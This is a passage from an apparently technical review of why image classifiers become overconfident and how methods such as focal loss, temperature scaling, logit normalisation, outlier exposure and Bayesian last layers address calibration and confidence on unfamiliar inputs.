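If gradient descent adjusts the gap c directly, the slope of the training loss is −1/(1 + e^c). The steps shrink as the gap widens, so c grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps. A gap that starts at zero takes about 40 times as many steps to reach 6 as to reach 2.20.

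The vector ŵ points in the direction that a support vector machine would choose. The training examples nearest the boundary have the smallest gaps, so late in training they contribute almost all of the gradient. Soudry and colleagues show that the weights approach this direction very slowly, so accuracy on new data may keep improving long after the training error reaches zero. Meanwhile, the loss on any test example that ŵ misclassifies grows in proportion to ln t.

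They saw similar behaviour in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 without weight decay.

| Epoch | Length of last layer's weights | Training loss | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 200 | 19.6 | 0.02 | 0.6% | 0.77 | 11.1% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.002 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 2,000 | 25.9 | 0.0001 | 0% | 1.01 | 8.92% |
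| 4,000 | 27.54 | 0.00003 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

At the end of training, the network misclassified 8.9% of the validation images. If these images accounted for nearly all of the validation loss, their average loss was about 13, which corresponds to a probability of about two in a million for the correct class.

Soudry and colleagues conclude that the rising validation loss doesn't mean the network is getting worse, and advise using the validation error to decide when to stop training. That is good advice for someone who needs only the labels, but the self-driving car and the diagnostic system also act on the confidence, so for them the network is getting worse.

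The theorem extends to deep networks only in special cases, such as training a single layer once the ReLU units have stopped switching on and off. But it explains why weight decay helps, because as the weights grow, the penalty on them eventually rises by more than the loss falls.

### Focal loss

Mukhoti and colleagues examined the same process in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, tracking correctly classified and misclassified test images separately. After the learning rate dropped at epoch 150, the average test loss and the ECE both rose. The whole increase in loss came from the misclassified images, as in the two-class example. The loss on the correctly classified images kept falling, and the network became more confident about both groups.

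Stopping training early, at the version of the network with the best ECE on validation images, improved test ECE but significantly increased test error. The features that reduce error were still developing while the network was becoming overconfident.

They instead replaced the likelihood loss with the focal loss, which Lin and colleagues had introduced in 2017. If p is the probability of the correct class, the focal loss is

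−(1 − p)^γ ln p,

where γ is a positive number that the experimenter chooses. The extra factor is close to zero when p is close to one, so examples that the network already classifies confidently have little influence. The gradient is that of the likelihood loss multiplied by

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p.

With γ = 2, this multiplier is 1.22 at p = 0.1 but only 0.03 at p = 0.9. Training therefore does much less to enlarge an example's logits once its correct class has reached a probability of 90%.

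As expected, the last layer's weights were longer with the focal loss at first, but those of the network trained with the likelihood loss overtook them between epochs 150 and 250, as that network became miscalibrated. Training with the likelihood loss usually aims to minimise the divergence between the labels and the predictions. Mukhoti and colleagues also prove that the focal loss is at least as large as this divergence minus γ times the entropy of the predictions, so minimising the focal loss tends to favour predictions that are more spread out.

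The focal loss still favors larger logits because, if every training example has one definite label, the loss is lowest at p = 1. In the two-class example with γ = 2, the logit gap would eventually grow about a third as fast as with the likelihood loss.

Focal loss also lacks the likelihood loss's guarantee of calibration with unlimited data. For the scrawl that means a 1 in 70% of cases, the expected focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest when the classifier gives about 58% to "1", so even with unlimited data the classifier would be underconfident. The success of focal loss in practice suggests that this bias offsets some of the overconfidence from finite training sets.

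### Overconfidence without memorisation

A classifier can be overconfident even when it is too small to memorise its training set. Bai and colleagues studied logistic regression, the two-class linear classifier trained with the likelihood loss. They found that it is overconfident at every confidence level above 50%, even when the labels follow a logistic model and there are many more examples than weights. In one simulation it was visibly overconfident with 2,000 examples and 100 weights.

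The cause is the error in the fitted weights ŵ. When the inputs follow a standard bell curve, the accuracy at confidence p is the average of

σ( (‖w‖/‖ŵ‖) cos θ · σ⁻¹(p) + ‖w‖ sin θ · Z ),

where σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), θ is the angle between the fitted and true weights, and Z is a random draw from the bell curve. If the fitted weights pointed in exactly the right direction and had the right length, this would equal p.

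Suppose the true and fitted weight vectors both have length 2, and the cosine of the angle θ between them is 0.95. Among inputs that the classifier labels with 90% confidence, the average true probability of the predicted class is about 87.5%. Part of the high score on these inputs comes from the error in the weights, which is unrelated to their labels. The overconfidence is worse when the fitted vector is longer than the true one.

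The effect is proportional to d/n, where d is the number of weights and n the number of examples, so ten times as much data reduces it to about a tenth. The theorem assumes both numbers are large. If the number of weights stays fixed while the data grows, the small remaining error is about equally likely to be overconfidence or underconfidence. Bai and colleagues also report that regularisation usually reduces the calibration error, and they construct another type of two-class model that is underconfident at some confidence levels.

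A model can therefore be overconfident without memorising its training data. But logistic regression is still overconfident because its weights fit chance patterns in a finite sample, so the result broadens the overfitting explanation more than it contradicts it. The result also can't explain much of the 16.53% that Guo and colleagues measured, unless deep networks behave like logistic regression with far too little data.

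### When the likelihood loss gives calibration

The likelihood loss is a proper loss, which means that its expected value is lowest when the classifier predicts the true probability. Real classifiers can't reach that minimum. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) ask why some of them are well calibrated anyway.

Their answer is that a classifier is calibrated if no relabelling of its probabilities would lower its expected loss. Suppose a classifier is right on only 80% of the inputs to which it gives 90%. Changing every 90% to 80% would lower the expected loss, so the classifier is not calibrated. If it is right on 90% of them, any change to the 90% would raise the expected loss. In either case, the overall loss can be far from the lowest possible. In the two-class example, the network with a gap of 6 is not calibrated, because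 dividing its logits by 2.73 lowers the test loss from 0.602 to 0.325.

A network can't represent every possible relabelling, such as one that treats 90.0% and 90.1% completely differently. Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gradual changes and use the smooth calibration error. This also avoids another weakness of the ECE, which can jump when the outputs barely change. Suppose half of all inputs belong to class A and half to class B, and a classifier gives A a probability of exactly 50% on every input. It is perfectly calibrated. If it instead gives A 49.9% on the inputs that belong to A and 50.1% on the others, A is always correct at 49.9% and never at 50.1%, so the exact calibration error jumps from zero to about 50%. The smooth calibration error rises only to 0.05%.

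For the squared loss, the square of the smooth calibration error is provably at most the reduction in loss that a gradual relabelling could achieve. So if no such relabelling can reduce the loss by more than 0.0001, this error is at most 1%.

Logistic regression can fail the condition even with unlimited data. In one of their examples, the inputs are single numbers, spread evenly from −3 to 1 for the first class and from −1 to 3 for the second. The true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. The best one gives about 79% at 0.9, where the truth is 50%, and about 83% at 1.1, where the truth is 100%. A relabelling that moved these two values apart would lower the loss, but logistic regression cannot represent it.

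A deep network can represent such a relabelling with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a well-trained network will already have made any easy improvement of this kind. But training only makes improvements that reduce the training loss, while calibration depends on the test loss. They argue that older image classifiers fitted small datasets completely, so the two losses diverged, whereas newer models train on so much data that the losses are nearly the same. They present this as a heuristic explanation, since their theorems concern the loss over the whole distribution, not a finite training set.

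### Newer image classifiers

By 2021, the trend that Guo and colleagues had found no longer held for the most accurate networks. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which don't use convolutions, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated on ImageNet. They remained better calibrated than older networks after temperature scaling, so the difference wasn't only due to the overall size of the logits.

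Some of the earlier patterns still held within model families. Larger networks usually had higher calibration error, though they were also more accurate. Longer pretraining also made networks more accurate and worse calibrated, the same combination that Guo and colleagues saw late in training.

More pretraining data had no consistent effect on calibration. Minderer and colleagues compared versions of a ResNet-based network pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, the ECEs were 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85% for a small version and 2.72%, 3.11% and 2.36% for a larger one. These figures seem to be only weak evidence against Błasiok and colleagues' suggestion that large datasets explain the better calibration. The networks were all fine-tuned on ImageNet and could still have overfitted its 1.3 million images. Temperature scaling also removes the average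 overconfidence that Błasiok and colleagues' explanation would predict.

Minderer and colleagues speculate that the design of the newer networks, especially their lack of convolutions, improves their calibration. Later results make this less likely. *Beyond Overconfidence* includes ConvNeXt, which is convolutional, among the models that are underconfident, whereas the 2017 networks were overconfident. ConvNeXt classified 86.2% of ImageNet images correctly with an ECE of 9.4%, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the transformer's to 2.1%.

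Label smoothing, a common form of regularisation, shows how training can make a network underconfident. It replaces a definite label with, say, 90% for the given class and 10% for the rest. In the two-class example, the training loss is then lowest at a gap of 2.20, which gives a confidence of 90%, even if the network is right on 95% of new inputs. The models in *Beyond Overconfidence* differ in design, pretraining and regularisation all at once, so comparing them doesn't show which of these caused the change.

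The same study also fine-tuned networks on four medical image collections, ranging from about 800 images to more than 110,000. Convolutional networks, old and new, were consistently better calibrated than transformers on these collections. A ranking of designs by calibration on ImageNet therefore doesn't carry over to other kinds of images.

In 2026, researchers still treat calibration as an unsolved problem for networks trained from scratch on small datasets. *Calibration in One Go* (Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera, 2026) compares several corrections, including temperature scaling and label smoothing, on ResNets trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It also proposes updating the last layer more slowly than the rest of the network. This method adds no weights, needs no held-out images, and generally matched or outperformed corrections applied after training. The paper uses the likelihood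 loss and the Brier score as its main measures because no single number captures both accuracy and calibration, and it reports the ECE in an appendix.

Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, report a median confidence above 99.999% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% for another on CIFAR-100. A ResNet pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on a smaller set of 200 classes had a median of 99.96%. They describe these networks as severely overconfident, but the medians alone can't establish that, because an accurate classifier could be calibrated and still have a very high median confidence if its mistakes were concentrated among low-confidence images.

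## Whether a calibrated classifier still trusts rubbish

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on handwritten digits and still assign 100% probability to "5" when shown static. Static never occurs among the digits, so changing the classifier's output on it would leave the calibration error on digits at zero, and a test set of digits wouldn't reveal the change.

A real network could do the same. A unit that responds only when neighbouring pixels differ as much as they do in static could add 20 to the logit for "5" without changing the network's outputs on any digit. Even if one image in a million is static, changing the outputs on static can raise the ECE by at most 0.0002 percentage points.

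Even when static is common, a calibrated classifier can be as confident about static as it is about digits. Suppose half of the images are digits, of which the classifier gets 98% right, and half are static, for which every label counts as wrong. Overall, 49% of its labels are right, so if it gave every image a confidence of 49%, it would be perfectly calibrated on this mixture.

A poorly calibrated classifier can also reject rubbish. Suppose a classifier is 99.75% confident on every digit but gets only 90% of them right, and assigns static a probability of 10% for each class. A threshold of 50% accepts every digit and rejects all the static, yet the ECE on digits is 9.75%. An RBF network could behave like this, because its probabilities even out far from its centres. In the earlier example with γ = 0.02, multiplying all the weights by ten makes the gaps between logits ten times as large,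 which can cause severe overconfidence on digits. But the distance beyond which Hein and colleagues guarantee nearly equal probabilities increases only from 21.5 to 24.0, and Gaussian static is about 29 from a typical digit.

### Temperature scaling on distant inputs

Temperature scaling fits its divisor T on familiar images, so the network's output on distant inputs has no influence on T. Dividing by T can't stop a ReLU network's confidence from approaching 100% either. Once a ray has entered its last linear region, the gap between the top two logits is αa + β, where a is the scaling factor of the input and α is positive. With two classes, the confidence that corresponds to a gap G occurs at

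a = (G − β)/α.

After temperature scaling, the same confidence occurs at

a′ = (TG − β)/α = Ta + (T − 1)β/α.

The last term is constant, so it matters less as a grows, and the ratio a′/a approaches T. The table shows this for a gap of 0.5a − 1.

| Confidence | a without scaling | a with T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 4 | 6 |
| 98.2% | 10 | 18 |
| 99.99% | 20 | 38 |

Hein and colleagues conclude that rescaling the softmax can't detect these inputs, and that an option to reject low-confidence inputs won't help either.

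Moving the high-confidence region outwards can still make a difference for images, because pixel values have a limited range. If one class's logit for static is 5 higher than each of the other nine, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence from 94% to 58%. But the same temperature also lowers the confidence on digits. With two classes, it doesn't change how inputs rank by confidence, so the AUROC between digits and static stays the same. With more classes the ranking can change, but T isn't fitted to separate static from digits.

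A temperature below 1 has the opposite effect. It corrects an underconfident classifier by widening all the gaps between logits, including those on rubbish. With T = 0.5, static that was classified with 58% confidence would get 94%, so calibrating the classifier would make it more overconfident about static.

### Calibration as inputs change

One can also measure calibration on inputs that fall between familiar photographs and static, because these inputs have changed but still have correct labels. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on photographs with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. They also tested a network that predicts clicks on online advertisements, using data from the company Criteo in which they replaced a growing share of the categorical values with random ones. The table gives the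 median and upper quartile of the ECE over the altered versions of each dataset.

| Data | ECE | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet | upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
| Criteo | median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 10.0% |
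| Criteo | upper quartile | 13.5% | 14.9% | 14.1% |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling removed about three-fifths of the median error but less than two-fifths of the error at the upper quartile. On the advertising data, it was worse than no correction. Ensembles did best on the photographs. Their extra capacity doesn't explain this advantage, because networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals.

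Inputs from no known class have no correct label, so Ovadia and colleagues compared how spread out the predictions were. When they showed photographs of house numbers to networks trained on CIFAR-10, the temperature-scaled network gave the most spread-out predictions of any method tested. Ensembles, however, were better calibrated on distorted photographs. For networks trained on MNIST, most methods gave high confidence to images of letters.

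*Beyond Overconfidence* found that temperature scaling can also do harm on photographs. The newer classifiers it tested were underconfident, so temperature scaling raised their confidence. Distorting the ImageNet photographs lowered accuracy more than confidence. Without temperature scaling, this reduced the classifiers' underconfidence, and their ECE fell as the distortion increased. With temperature scaling, there was no underconfidence left to offset the larger drop in accuracy. At the two highest of five distortion levels, the ECE of EVA, one of the newer transformers, was 1.8 and 3.4 percentage points higher with temperature scaling than with no correction. More flexible corrections also made EVA's calibration worse at those levels.

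The same happened with undistorted photographs from other sources. Corrections fitted on ImageNet improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2, a set of newer photographs collected by the original procedure, but worsened it on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. They worsened EVA's calibration even on ImageNet-V2. They helped an older ResNet and vision transformer on both sets, though less on ImageNet-A. *Beyond Overconfidence* also reports that the newer models still had lower calibration errors than the older ones after correction, even under severe shifts.

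This difference makes sense if the older networks began overconfident. They are even more overconfident on unfamiliar photographs, so lowering their confidence helps there, whereas raising an underconfident network's confidence makes matters worse. A temperature below 1 might also explain the advertising result.

### Restraining the logits

Poor calibration and confidence in rubbish may share a cause, although neither implies the other. The likelihood loss keeps enlarging the logits during training, which could inflate confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022) tracked the average length of the logit vector during training. It increased both for CIFAR-10 images and for house numbers, which the network never saw in training.

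Their remedy, logit normalisation, removes the incentive to lengthen the vector. If z is the vector of logits and ‖z‖ its length, they apply the likelihood loss to

z / (τ‖z‖).

With τ = 0.04, this vector always has length 25, so the network can lower its loss only by changing the direction of z. τ has to be small, because with ten classes and τ = 1 the loss could never fall below 0.80. After training, the softmax receives the original logits z.

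The method made unfamiliar images much easier to detect from softmax confidence. The average AUROC over six collections of these images rose from 0.916 to 0.969 for a network trained on CIFAR-10, and from 0.751 to 0.857 for one trained on CIFAR-100. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed.

The CIFAR-10 network's ECE was 66.95%, compared with 3.20% for ordinary training. Since it classified 94.7% of the test images correctly, its average confidence must have been only about 28%. Temperature scaling reduced its ECE to 0.41% and the ordinary network's to 0.66%. Before that correction, it was the better detector despite being far worse calibrated.

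Wei and colleagues also tried to shorten the logits directly, by adding a penalty on their length to the likelihood loss. The last column of the table is calculated rather than measured. The calculation assumes that the logits have the average lengths shown and point straight at one class, and that the temperature is set to give 95% confidence on a CIFAR-10 image.

| Training | Length, CIFAR-10 | Length, house numbers | AUROC, six collections | Confidence on a house number |
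|---|---|---|---|---|
| likelihood loss | 12.80 | 10.91 | 0.916 | 90% |
| with length penalty | 1.90 | 1.74 | 0.733 | 92% |
| logit normalisation | 1.48 | 0.49 | 0.969 | 38% |

The penalty shortened the logits by a factor of more than six but made detection worse. It shortened them by nearly the same factor for CIFAR-10 images and house numbers, much as a temperature would. Logit normalisation, by contrast, left the CIFAR-10 logits three times as long as those for house numbers, a ratio that no single temperature can change. Training problems may explain some of the penalty's poor result, since the network sometimes failed to converge when the penalty was strong.

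The growth of the logits therefore explains why ordinary training can inflate confidence on all kinds of input, and why a temperature above 1 lowers it on all of them. It doesn't explain why the logits for a house number are nearly as long as those for a familiar photograph. That depends on which features the network finds in each. The loss in logit normalisation doesn't depend on length, so it doesn't directly reward the threefold difference either. One possible explanation is that unfamiliar images contain fewer of the features that distinguish the classes, as Pearce and colleagues argue, and that the pressure to lengthen every logit vector normally hides this.

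The growth of logits during training also cannot explain confidence far from the data. The weights are fixed after training, and the gaps between logits grow because the input grows. Smaller logits delay high confidence along a ray, as a higher temperature does, but a ReLU network trained with logit normalisation still meets the conditions of Hein and colleagues' theorem when the softmax receives its original logits.

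### Label smoothing and the detection of errors

Lowering confidence can also erase useful differences between familiar inputs. A classifier that is right on 90% of its inputs and assigns 90% confidence to every prediction is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help find the mistakes. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues tested whether methods that improve calibration have this effect in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* (2023), using AUROC to measure how well confidence separates correct predictions from incorrect ones.

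| Training of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, correct against incorrect |
|---|---|
| likelihood loss | 0.908 |
| focal loss | 0.907 |
| mixup (training on blends of two images) | 0.869 |
| label smoothing | 0.819 |

Label smoothing improved the ECE but worsened the ranking the most. It lowered the confidence of correct predictions so much that it overlapped more with the confidence of incorrect ones. Three other network designs showed drops of 0.06 to 0.08 on CIFAR-10 and mostly smaller drops on CIFAR-100.

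Calibration can improve without this damage. Focal loss reduced this ResNet's ECE from 4.14% to 1.60% and left the ranking almost unchanged, though it did slightly worse on some other networks. These tests used only familiar images, so they don't show how label smoothing affects confidence on static or other rubbish.

A method that improves the detection of unfamiliar images can have the same side effect. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that logit normalisation lowered the AUROC between correct and incorrect predictions from 0.849 to 0.796 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100. They explain the conflict by comparing the ideal rules for the two tasks. To avoid errors on familiar inputs, a classifier should accept an input x if

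max p(y|x) ≥ 1 − c,

where c is the cost of declining to answer, as a fraction of the cost of an error. To avoid out-of-distribution inputs, it should accept x if

p(x|in) / p(x|out) > (1 − π)/π,

where π is the share of inputs that are in distribution. The first rule depends on which class is likely, and the second on whether the input is likely to be familiar at all.

The two rules can differ widely, as the earlier example of two bell curves centred at −1 and +1 shows. Suppose that the penalty for declining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, so c = 0.2. The first rule then rejects measurements between about −0.7 and 0.7, where the two classes are hard to tell apart. Now suppose that half of all measurements are out of distribution and spread evenly from −20 to 20. The second rule accepts everything between about −3 and 3 and rejects the rest. The first rule therefore accepts a measurement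 of 10 with near certainty, while the second rejects it. Fitting a temperature to the two classes would not change that, because the first rule already uses the true conditional probabilities.

If the centres were at −4 and +4 instead, familiar measurements near zero would be rare, and both rules would reject them. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this overlap is why softmax confidence is a strong baseline for both tasks. It detects unfamiliar inputs that fall between the classes but misses those beyond them.

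## Ways to make a classifier reject rubbish

A classifier can reject static only if something in its training data, its design or the score computed from its outputs separates static from familiar inputs. Changing the training data is the oldest approach. Bromley and Denker were training digit classifiers on rubbish in 1993.

### Retraining on fooling images and static

Nguyen and colleagues added an eleventh class to their digit network and filled it with 6,000 images evolved to fool the original network, about as many images as each digit had. They then evolved new images against the retrained network, added 1,000 of those and trained again. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. They could still evolve images that the newest network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

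Retraining worked better on ImageNet, where the median confidence of newly evolved patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. This required 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class had. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that evolved patterns are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits. They also tested the retrained network on 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, which uses the same encoding, and it classified 45 as fooling images. The network had apparently learned to recognise the encoding's style, so the drop in confidence is little evidence that it would reject static or images made by gradient ascent.

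Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on Gaussian noise until it made no errors on the noise, without losing accuracy on digits. Changing the noise by one gradient sign step produced rubbish that the network again classified as digits. Random noise rarely aligns with a network's weights, so training on it does little to suppress the network's response to patterns that align with them.

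Suhail, Afroz and Sethi (2025), in *TIE*, return to the idea of a rubbish class that grows during training. The class starts with Gaussian noise. After each pass through the training data, a second network learns to generate images that the classifier will assign to chosen classes. If the classifier is clearly less certain about a generated image than about typical training images, that image joins the rubbish class. A network trained this way on CIFAR-10 put 88.2% of house-number images and 83.6% of CIFAR-100 images in the rubbish class. With a fixed rubbish class of noise, the figures were 25.1% and 39.2%.

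These gains are large, but Suhail and colleagues measured them on other image collections, not with a new search for fooling images. Their rule also fills the rubbish class with generated images that the classifier is uncertain about, so it would miss fooling images, which get high confidence.

### Outlier exposure

Real images are a more varied source of rubbish. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, keep the original classes and train the network to give them equal probabilities on a large collection of unrelated images. The loss is

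average of −ln p_y(x) over familiar inputs + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ ln p_k(x′) over outliers,

where λ sets the weight of the outliers. With ten classes, the loss on an outlier is 2.30 if all the probabilities are equal. It is 6.12 if one class gets 99% and the others share the rest equally.

Outlier exposure gives weight to some of the inputs that the ordinary likelihood loss ignores. Let p_in and p_out be the densities of the familiar inputs and the outliers, and let π_k be the true probability of class k. If a classifier could output any probabilities at each input, it would minimise the expected loss by giving class k

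(p_in(x) π_k + λ p_out(x)/K) / (p_in(x) + λ p_out(x)).

Suppose λ is 0.5, there are ten classes, and an input is ten times as probable among the outliers as among the familiar images. The best confidence is then 1.5/6, or 25%, even if the input's class would be certain were it a familiar image. Where both densities are zero, the formula gives 0/0, and the network extrapolates as before.

Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained networks for ten passes through the data. For the CIFAR and house-number networks, they took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, after removing CIFAR's own pictures. They tested on other kinds of unfamiliar image, using softmax confidence as the score. False alarms in the table are the familiar images that a threshold flags when it catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

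| Trained on | False alarms before | False alarms after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Places365 (photographs of scenes) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

The method also worked on text. For a classifier of film reviews exposed to sentences from Wikipedia, the AUROC rose from 0.616 to 0.893.

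The house-number network, trained with natural images as outliers, could also detect kinds of outlier it hadn't seen, such as emojis and photographed letters. Variety in the training outliers seems to matter. When images distorted with noise were used as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting new kinds of unfamiliar image.

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* points out that someone has to scrape, curate or download suitable outliers. 80 Million Tiny Images is no longer available, so later experiments often use a set of 300,000 random images that Hendrycks and colleagues released.

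### Training on the worst noise nearby

Hein and colleagues chose noise as their rubbish, so that they would not have to guess which real images a classifier might meet. Their simpler method minimises

(1/N) Σ −ln p_{y_i}(x_i) + λ E[max_k ln p_k(Z)],

where Z is a random noise image. The second term is the logarithm of the confidence on the noise, which is lowest when all the classes have equal probabilities. With λ = 1, half of each training batch is noise.

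Their stronger method searches near each noise image for the most confident input and trains on that instead:

(1/N) Σ −ln p_{y_i}(x_i) + λ E[max_{‖u−Z‖∞ ≤ ε} max_k ln p_k(u)].

The condition on u means that each of its pixels must be within ε of the same pixel in the noise image, where ε is 30% of the range from black to white. The final test used 200 gradient steps to find each u, compared with 40 in training, so the network faced a harder search than it had trained against.

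The table gives the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Images shown | Standard training | Noise training | Worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test images | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| noise after search | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

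Noise training lowered confidence on ordinary noise to the minimum for ten classes but left it near 100% on searched noise, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had found with static. Worst-case training lowered confidence on both kinds of noise, with a slightly lower error rate on CIFAR-10 than standard training. Neither method changed confidence on CIFAR-100 images or pictures of classrooms, so learning to recognise noise did not help the network with objects outside its classes.

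The test on searched noise used the same kind of noise and the same ε as training, so the good result covers only the neighbourhood that the network trained on. The theorem for ReLU networks still applies further away. Hein and colleagues could still raise the confidence to 99.9% by scaling up static, though the median factor needed for the CIFAR-10 network increased from 8.1 to 45.3. For CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9. When they clipped the scaled static back to valid pixel values, the CIFAR-10 network had more than 95% confidence in 3.4% of the images, compared with 99.9% of them after standard training. The house-number network still had more than 95% confidence in 50.2% of them, even though its average confidence on searched noise was only 10.1%.

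### Rubbish between the classes

Noise is easy to recognise, so a classifier may learn more from rubbish that resembles its training data. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, make such images with optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Their method has four steps:

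1. A network compresses each training image into a short list of numbers, its code, and learns to turn codes back into images.
2. The method draws random points and assigns each to a training code, adjusting the assignment until every code receives an equal share. This divides the space into cells, one for each code.
3. It looks for neighbouring cells whose codes point in very different directions, and keeps the 10% of borders where the angle is largest.
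4. It mixes the two codes on either side of such a border and turns the result into an image. These images make up half of each training batch, and the classifier learns to give them equal probabilities.

They compared this with earlier methods on CIFAR-10. The last three columns give average confidence.

| Training | Test error | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Searched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
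| standard | 5.8% | 84.2% | 86.0% | 98.9% |
| noise | 8.6% | 71.6% | 80.2% | 43.0% |
| worst-case noise | 6.9% | 82.2% | 82.4% | 10.0% |
| outlier exposure | 6.8% | 55.8% | 80.9% | 91.2% |
| optimal transport | 7.5% | 13.2% | 64.8% | 26.4% |

The new images helped most with house numbers and CIFAR-100. Worst-case training remained better against searched noise, which it trains on. Outlier exposure gave little protection against that noise, though it works well on ordinary unfamiliar photographs.

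Comparisons between these methods depend heavily on the details of training. Hein and colleagues measured 26.3% confidence on house numbers after worst-case training, but Tang and colleagues got 82.2% when they ran the same method on a different network.

The gains on ImageNet were small. With thresholds that accepted 95% of ImageNet photographs, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell by less than 4 percentage points on four collections and rose slightly on a fifth. The classifier's error rate increased from 23.9% to 26.4%.

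Tang and colleagues also state that their method doesn't harm calibration on familiar images, but their ImageNet figures are inconsistent with each other. They report that the classifier had an average confidence of 88.9% on test photographs and got 73.6% of them right. The expected calibration error (ECE) can't be smaller than the gap between these two numbers, about 15 percentage points, yet they report an ECE below 5% for every method on ImageNet.

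### Distance from the training features

Changing the network's design could make rejection depend less on the choice of rubbish. RBF networks reject static, but they generalise poorly because they compare pixels. DUQ and SNGP, two designs from 2020, compare learned features instead. DUQ gives each class a centre in feature space, and the class's output falls with distance from that centre. SNGP replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training features.

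Both designs would fail if the earlier layers mapped static to the same features as a digit, so they also limit how much those layers can stretch or shrink distances between inputs. This addresses the overlap in features that Pearce and colleagues blamed for many detection failures on colour photographs.

### A Bayesian last layer

An ordinary network has one value for each weight, although the training data would be consistent with many others. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, give the last layer's weights a bell curve with mean μ and covariance Σ, and average the predictions over it. For two classes and features φ, the averaged prediction is approximately the one that an ordinary network would make with the score

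z = μ·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

The numerator is the ordinary score, and φᵀΣφ is the variance of the score across the possible weights. If the features become ten times as large, so do the ordinary score and its standard deviation. Far from the data, the two therefore grow at the same rate, and z approaches a limit. Temperature scaling, by contrast, divides every score by the same number.

Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limit of |z| is at most ‖μ‖ / √((π/8)λ_min), where λ_min is the smallest variance of the weights in any direction. Suppose the ordinary score equals the length of the feature vector and each weight varies independently with standard deviation s.

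| Length of features | Ordinary layer | Bayesian, s = 0.2 | Bayesian, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 98.2% | 97.3% | 81.5% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.8% | 82.9% |
| limit | 100% | 99.97% | 83.1% |

With s = 0.2, the guarantee is nearly worthless, since the limit on confidence is 99.97%. With s = 1, the limit is much lower, but the classifier is also much less confident about an input with features of length 4, even though that input may well be familiar.

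The method can do better than the table suggests because the variance can differ between directions. Kristiadi and colleagues obtain Σ from a Laplace approximation, which measures how sharply the training loss curves around the trained weights. The training data constrain the weights in the directions that familiar features occupy, so the variance is small there. In other directions it stays close to its initial setting. An unfamiliar input therefore loses much more confidence if its features point in a new direction than if they are an enlarged copy of familiar features.

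This correction requires no retraining, and under the approximation it leaves every label unchanged because it never changes the sign of the score. The proof covers only two classes, though Kristiadi and colleagues report that the method also worked in experiments with more. A larger initial variance lowers confidence on distant inputs, but too large a variance makes the network underconfident on familiar ones.

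### An extra class that wins far away

An extra class with a constant logit can't keep up when another class's logit grows with distance. Training can give the extra class a growing logit too, but in an ordinary last layer the winner far away is then simply the class with the steepest slope. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, compute the extra class's logit from squared features:

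z_(K+1) = w₁φ₁² + … + w_dφ_d² + b,

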